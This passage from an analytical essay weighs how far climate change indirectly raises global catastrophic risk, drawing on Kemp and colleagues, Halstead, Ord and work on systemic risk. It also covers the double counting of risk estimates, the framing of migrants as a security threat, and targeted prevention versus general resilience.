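The sharpest disagreement over indirect effects concerns climate change. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argue that researchers have neglected its worst possible outcomes. They give four reasons for concern:

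- Past changes in climate played a role in the collapse or transformation of many societies, and in mass extinctions.
- Climate change could trigger other catastrophes, such as international conflict.
- It could put so many systems under stress that they fail together.
- It could make it much harder to recover from a different catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. They call this a latent risk, meaning one that stays dormant until conditions change.

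In one projection, about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by around 2070, compared with 30 million now. Many of these places are in countries that are already unstable, some of which have nuclear weapons or laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. This overlap suggests where problems might arise, but it doesn't show that heat would make a government lose control of its weapons. The projection also assumes fairly high emissions and population growth, and the measure of instability dates from 2021.

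Kemp and colleagues also argue that deep uncertainty calls for more caution, and mention a rule that ranks policies by their worst outcomes. The rule is little help in choosing between dangers, because the worst outcomes of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change could all be terrible.

Simon Beard and colleagues made the related objection in 2021 that most assessments go in one direction, from emissions to warming to damage, and pay too little attention to how people respond. They proposed starting from a possible catastrophe and working backwards to the conditions that could produce it, such as a "death spiral" in which failing societies and failing ecosystems make each other worse. But they conceded that nobody had yet described a convincing mechanism by which climate change could cause a global catastrophe, as Carl Sagan had done for nuclear war in 1983.

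The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warned that rising seas, crop failures and extreme heat would make whole regions uninhabitable and cause mass displacement. This displacement would be a humanitarian disaster, but it is less clear how much it would add to the risk of a larger catastrophe, since most displaced people stay in their own country and hosting refugees doesn't usually lead to war.

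John Halstead's best guess in *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2023) is that climate change has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of indirectly causing an existential catastrophe, and he struggles to get the figure above 1 in 1,000. He thinks the most plausible route from climate change to war between states is that damage to farming causes civil conflict, which then spreads across borders. He finds it hard to see how this could matter much for a war between the United States and either China or Russia. He finds a role in a war between India and Pakistan, or India and China, more plausible, though he thinks other causes matter much more there too.

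Halstead warns that there is almost no research on many of the inputs to his model, and the result is very sensitive to them. Suppose climate change raises the chance of a great-power war by one percentage point. If such a war adds 0.1 points to existential risk, the indirect risk is 1 in 100,000. If it adds 4 points, as war does in the earlier invented example, the indirect risk is 1 in 2,500, forty times as high. Much of the disagreement about climate change could therefore come from different views on whether humanity would recover from a great-power war.

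The two sides also estimate different things. Kemp and colleagues define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. Halstead's figure is for an existential catastrophe, so it would include such a disaster only if humanity never recovered. Climate change could add very little to the risk of extinction and still add noticeably to the risk of a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people.

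Extreme warming now looks less likely than it did a decade ago. Halstead puts the most likely warming under current policy at about 2.7°C, with roughly a 5% chance of 4°C. Ord has also become less worried, partly because the world is clearly not following the highest emissions scenario. In a published reply to "Climate Endgame", Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected that climate research already relies too much on implausibly high emissions scenarios. They have a point, but research that assumes extreme emissions can still leave out how governments would respond to the damage, so Kemp and colleagues may be right that cascades are neglected.

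### Small economic losses and large social ones

Halstead cites models in which 4°C of warming does damage equivalent to about 5% of the world's economic output, while average income grows by several hundred percent this century. Some sceptics infer that the social damage must also be small, because climate change could cause wars and mass migration only by first disrupting economies. On this view, the argument holds even though economic models leave out war, because the models include the losses that would have to cause it.

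The main weakness of this argument is that a world total can hide a regional disaster. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's people but about 2% of its economic output. If every country there lost half its income, world output would fall by only about 1%. Halstead himself thinks a significant fraction of low- and middle-income countries may end up poorer than they are today, and these are the countries where climate is most likely to contribute to conflict.

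Political reactions can also be out of proportion to economic losses. The price of rice tripled in 2007–08 after a record harvest, largely because governments panicked. On the Greek islands, refugee arrivals caused lasting hostility even though most of the refugees left within about a day.

But neither event came close to a global catastrophe, and economic growth should make future shocks easier to handle. Low estimates of average damage are therefore good evidence against a worldwide collapse but weak evidence against severe crises in poor regions. The estimates could also be too low. Halstead notes that the models he trusts most leave out tipping points, and that another type of model, whose methods he considers questionable, gives a loss closer to 25% at 4°C.

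### What estimates of total risk already include

Research on catastrophic risk used to treat each danger separately. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field, which grew from about 10 publications in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Jehn and colleagues report that critics find the danger-by-danger approach too simple, and recommend closer ties with research on systemic risk.

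*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, 2025) attempts to connect the two fields. The paper separates a hazard, such as a new virus, from the vulnerability of the societies it strikes and from the process that amplifies the damage. It argues that vulnerability is growing because the world is more interconnected, less diverse and more dependent on complicated technology. In one illustration, a hundred ladders lean against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all will. World trade similarly protects countries against a bad local harvest, but exposes them to the failure of a major exporter. The paper offers a way to organise thinking about these dangers, but doesn't estimate how much any of them adds to the risk.

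Anyone estimating the indirect risk has to avoid counting the same catastrophe twice. Halstead cites forecasters who gave an 8% chance of thermonuclear war by 2070. That figure should already include wars that begin with a drought or a refugee crisis, so adding a separate figure for nuclear wars caused by climate change would count those wars twice. If the forecasters overlooked such causes, their estimate should be higher, but nobody can tell from the number alone whether they did.

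Counting indirect effects may therefore change only how much of the risk people attribute to each cause, not the total. These shares can add up to more than 100%. If a particular war would happen only after both a drought and an arms race, preventing either one would prevent the war, so each is responsible for all of the risk of that war. Estimating how much risk a given policy would remove is more useful than dividing the total among causes.

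### Migrants as a security threat

If analysts treat mass migration as a risk factor, other people may come to see migrants as the danger. Lieven (2021), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, criticises American officials for prioritising great-power rivalry over climate change. He argues that a Defense Department report partly treated climate change as a cause of traditional threats, when it is a threat in its own right. A government that sees climate change this way may spend more on soldiers and border guards than on helping people adapt.

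Alarm about migrants could also make migration more dangerous. Leaders in Guinea and Iran blamed refugees for security crises, and violence or mass expulsions followed. A government that expects refugees to bring war is more likely to close its border, which traps people near the fighting and may make neighbouring countries less willing to take them in.

Using numbers carelessly can add to this alarm. *Systemic Cascading Risks* also called the World Bank's 216 million internal migrants "climate refugees" and acknowledged the mistake after Halstead pointed it out.

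In 2022 an experiment by Sabrina Arias and Christopher Blair found no evidence that drawing people's attention to climate migration increases their support for climate policy, as some campaigners hope it will. They also found that Americans and Germans were more willing to accept climate migrants than economic migrants, but most willing to accept refugees. They did not test what happens when politicians describe climate migrants as a threat, so the harm from such language is plausible but unmeasured.

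Ignoring the link between refugees and war would be a mistake, because the armed groups in Zaire's refugee camps were a real danger. Analysts can describe that danger precisely, as soldiers taking control of camps near a border, without suggesting that refugees in general cause wars.

### Targeted prevention or general resilience

Halstead concludes that people who want to prevent a great-power war should work directly on relations between the great powers, not on climate change. The structure of the network supports this conclusion, because many paths to catastrophe pass through such a war. A treaty or a reliable hotline could help whether the crisis began with a drought, a cyberattack or a disputed election, while reducing the effect of droughts would block only some of the paths.

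Money may also go further in reducing nuclear risk than in tackling climate change. Halstead puts spending on climate change at roughly $1 trillion a year, including about $10 billion from philanthropists. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, and then withdrew. Within climate finance, however, adaptation and resilience received only about 5%, according to *Systemic Cascading Risks*.

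Building general resilience doesn't require knowing which path a crisis will take. Emergency food supplies and quick-to-build shelters would be useful after a war, a pandemic or a flood. In the earlier example, cancelling the shock's effect on war lowers the risk of catastrophe from 1.48% to 1.40%. Resilience measures would achieve the same if they made a catastrophe about 5% less likely whether or not there was a war. If they made it 20% less likely, they would remove almost four times as much risk. But nobody knows what either reduction would cost, and a vague programme to "build resilience" might achieve nothing.

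Some measures combine the advantages of both approaches. Ord recommends better air filtration in shared buildings, and genetic sequencing that can detect an unfamiliar virus in a patient or in wastewater. Both target pandemics but would work against many pathogens, including unknown ones. They would also help against ordinary diseases such as flu and be hard to misuse.

Other precautions can create a latent risk. Kemp and colleagues discuss cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. If a war or an economic collapse stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise abruptly when societies were least able to cope. A grain reserve is safer in this respect, because the grain remains even if the programme that bought it ends.

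Targeted prevention therefore makes most sense for dangers that many paths to catastrophe share, above all war between nuclear powers. The resilience measures with the strongest case, such as grain reserves and cash payments before a flood, are worth their cost in ordinary bad years, so they would be good investments even if every estimate of cascading risk were too high.
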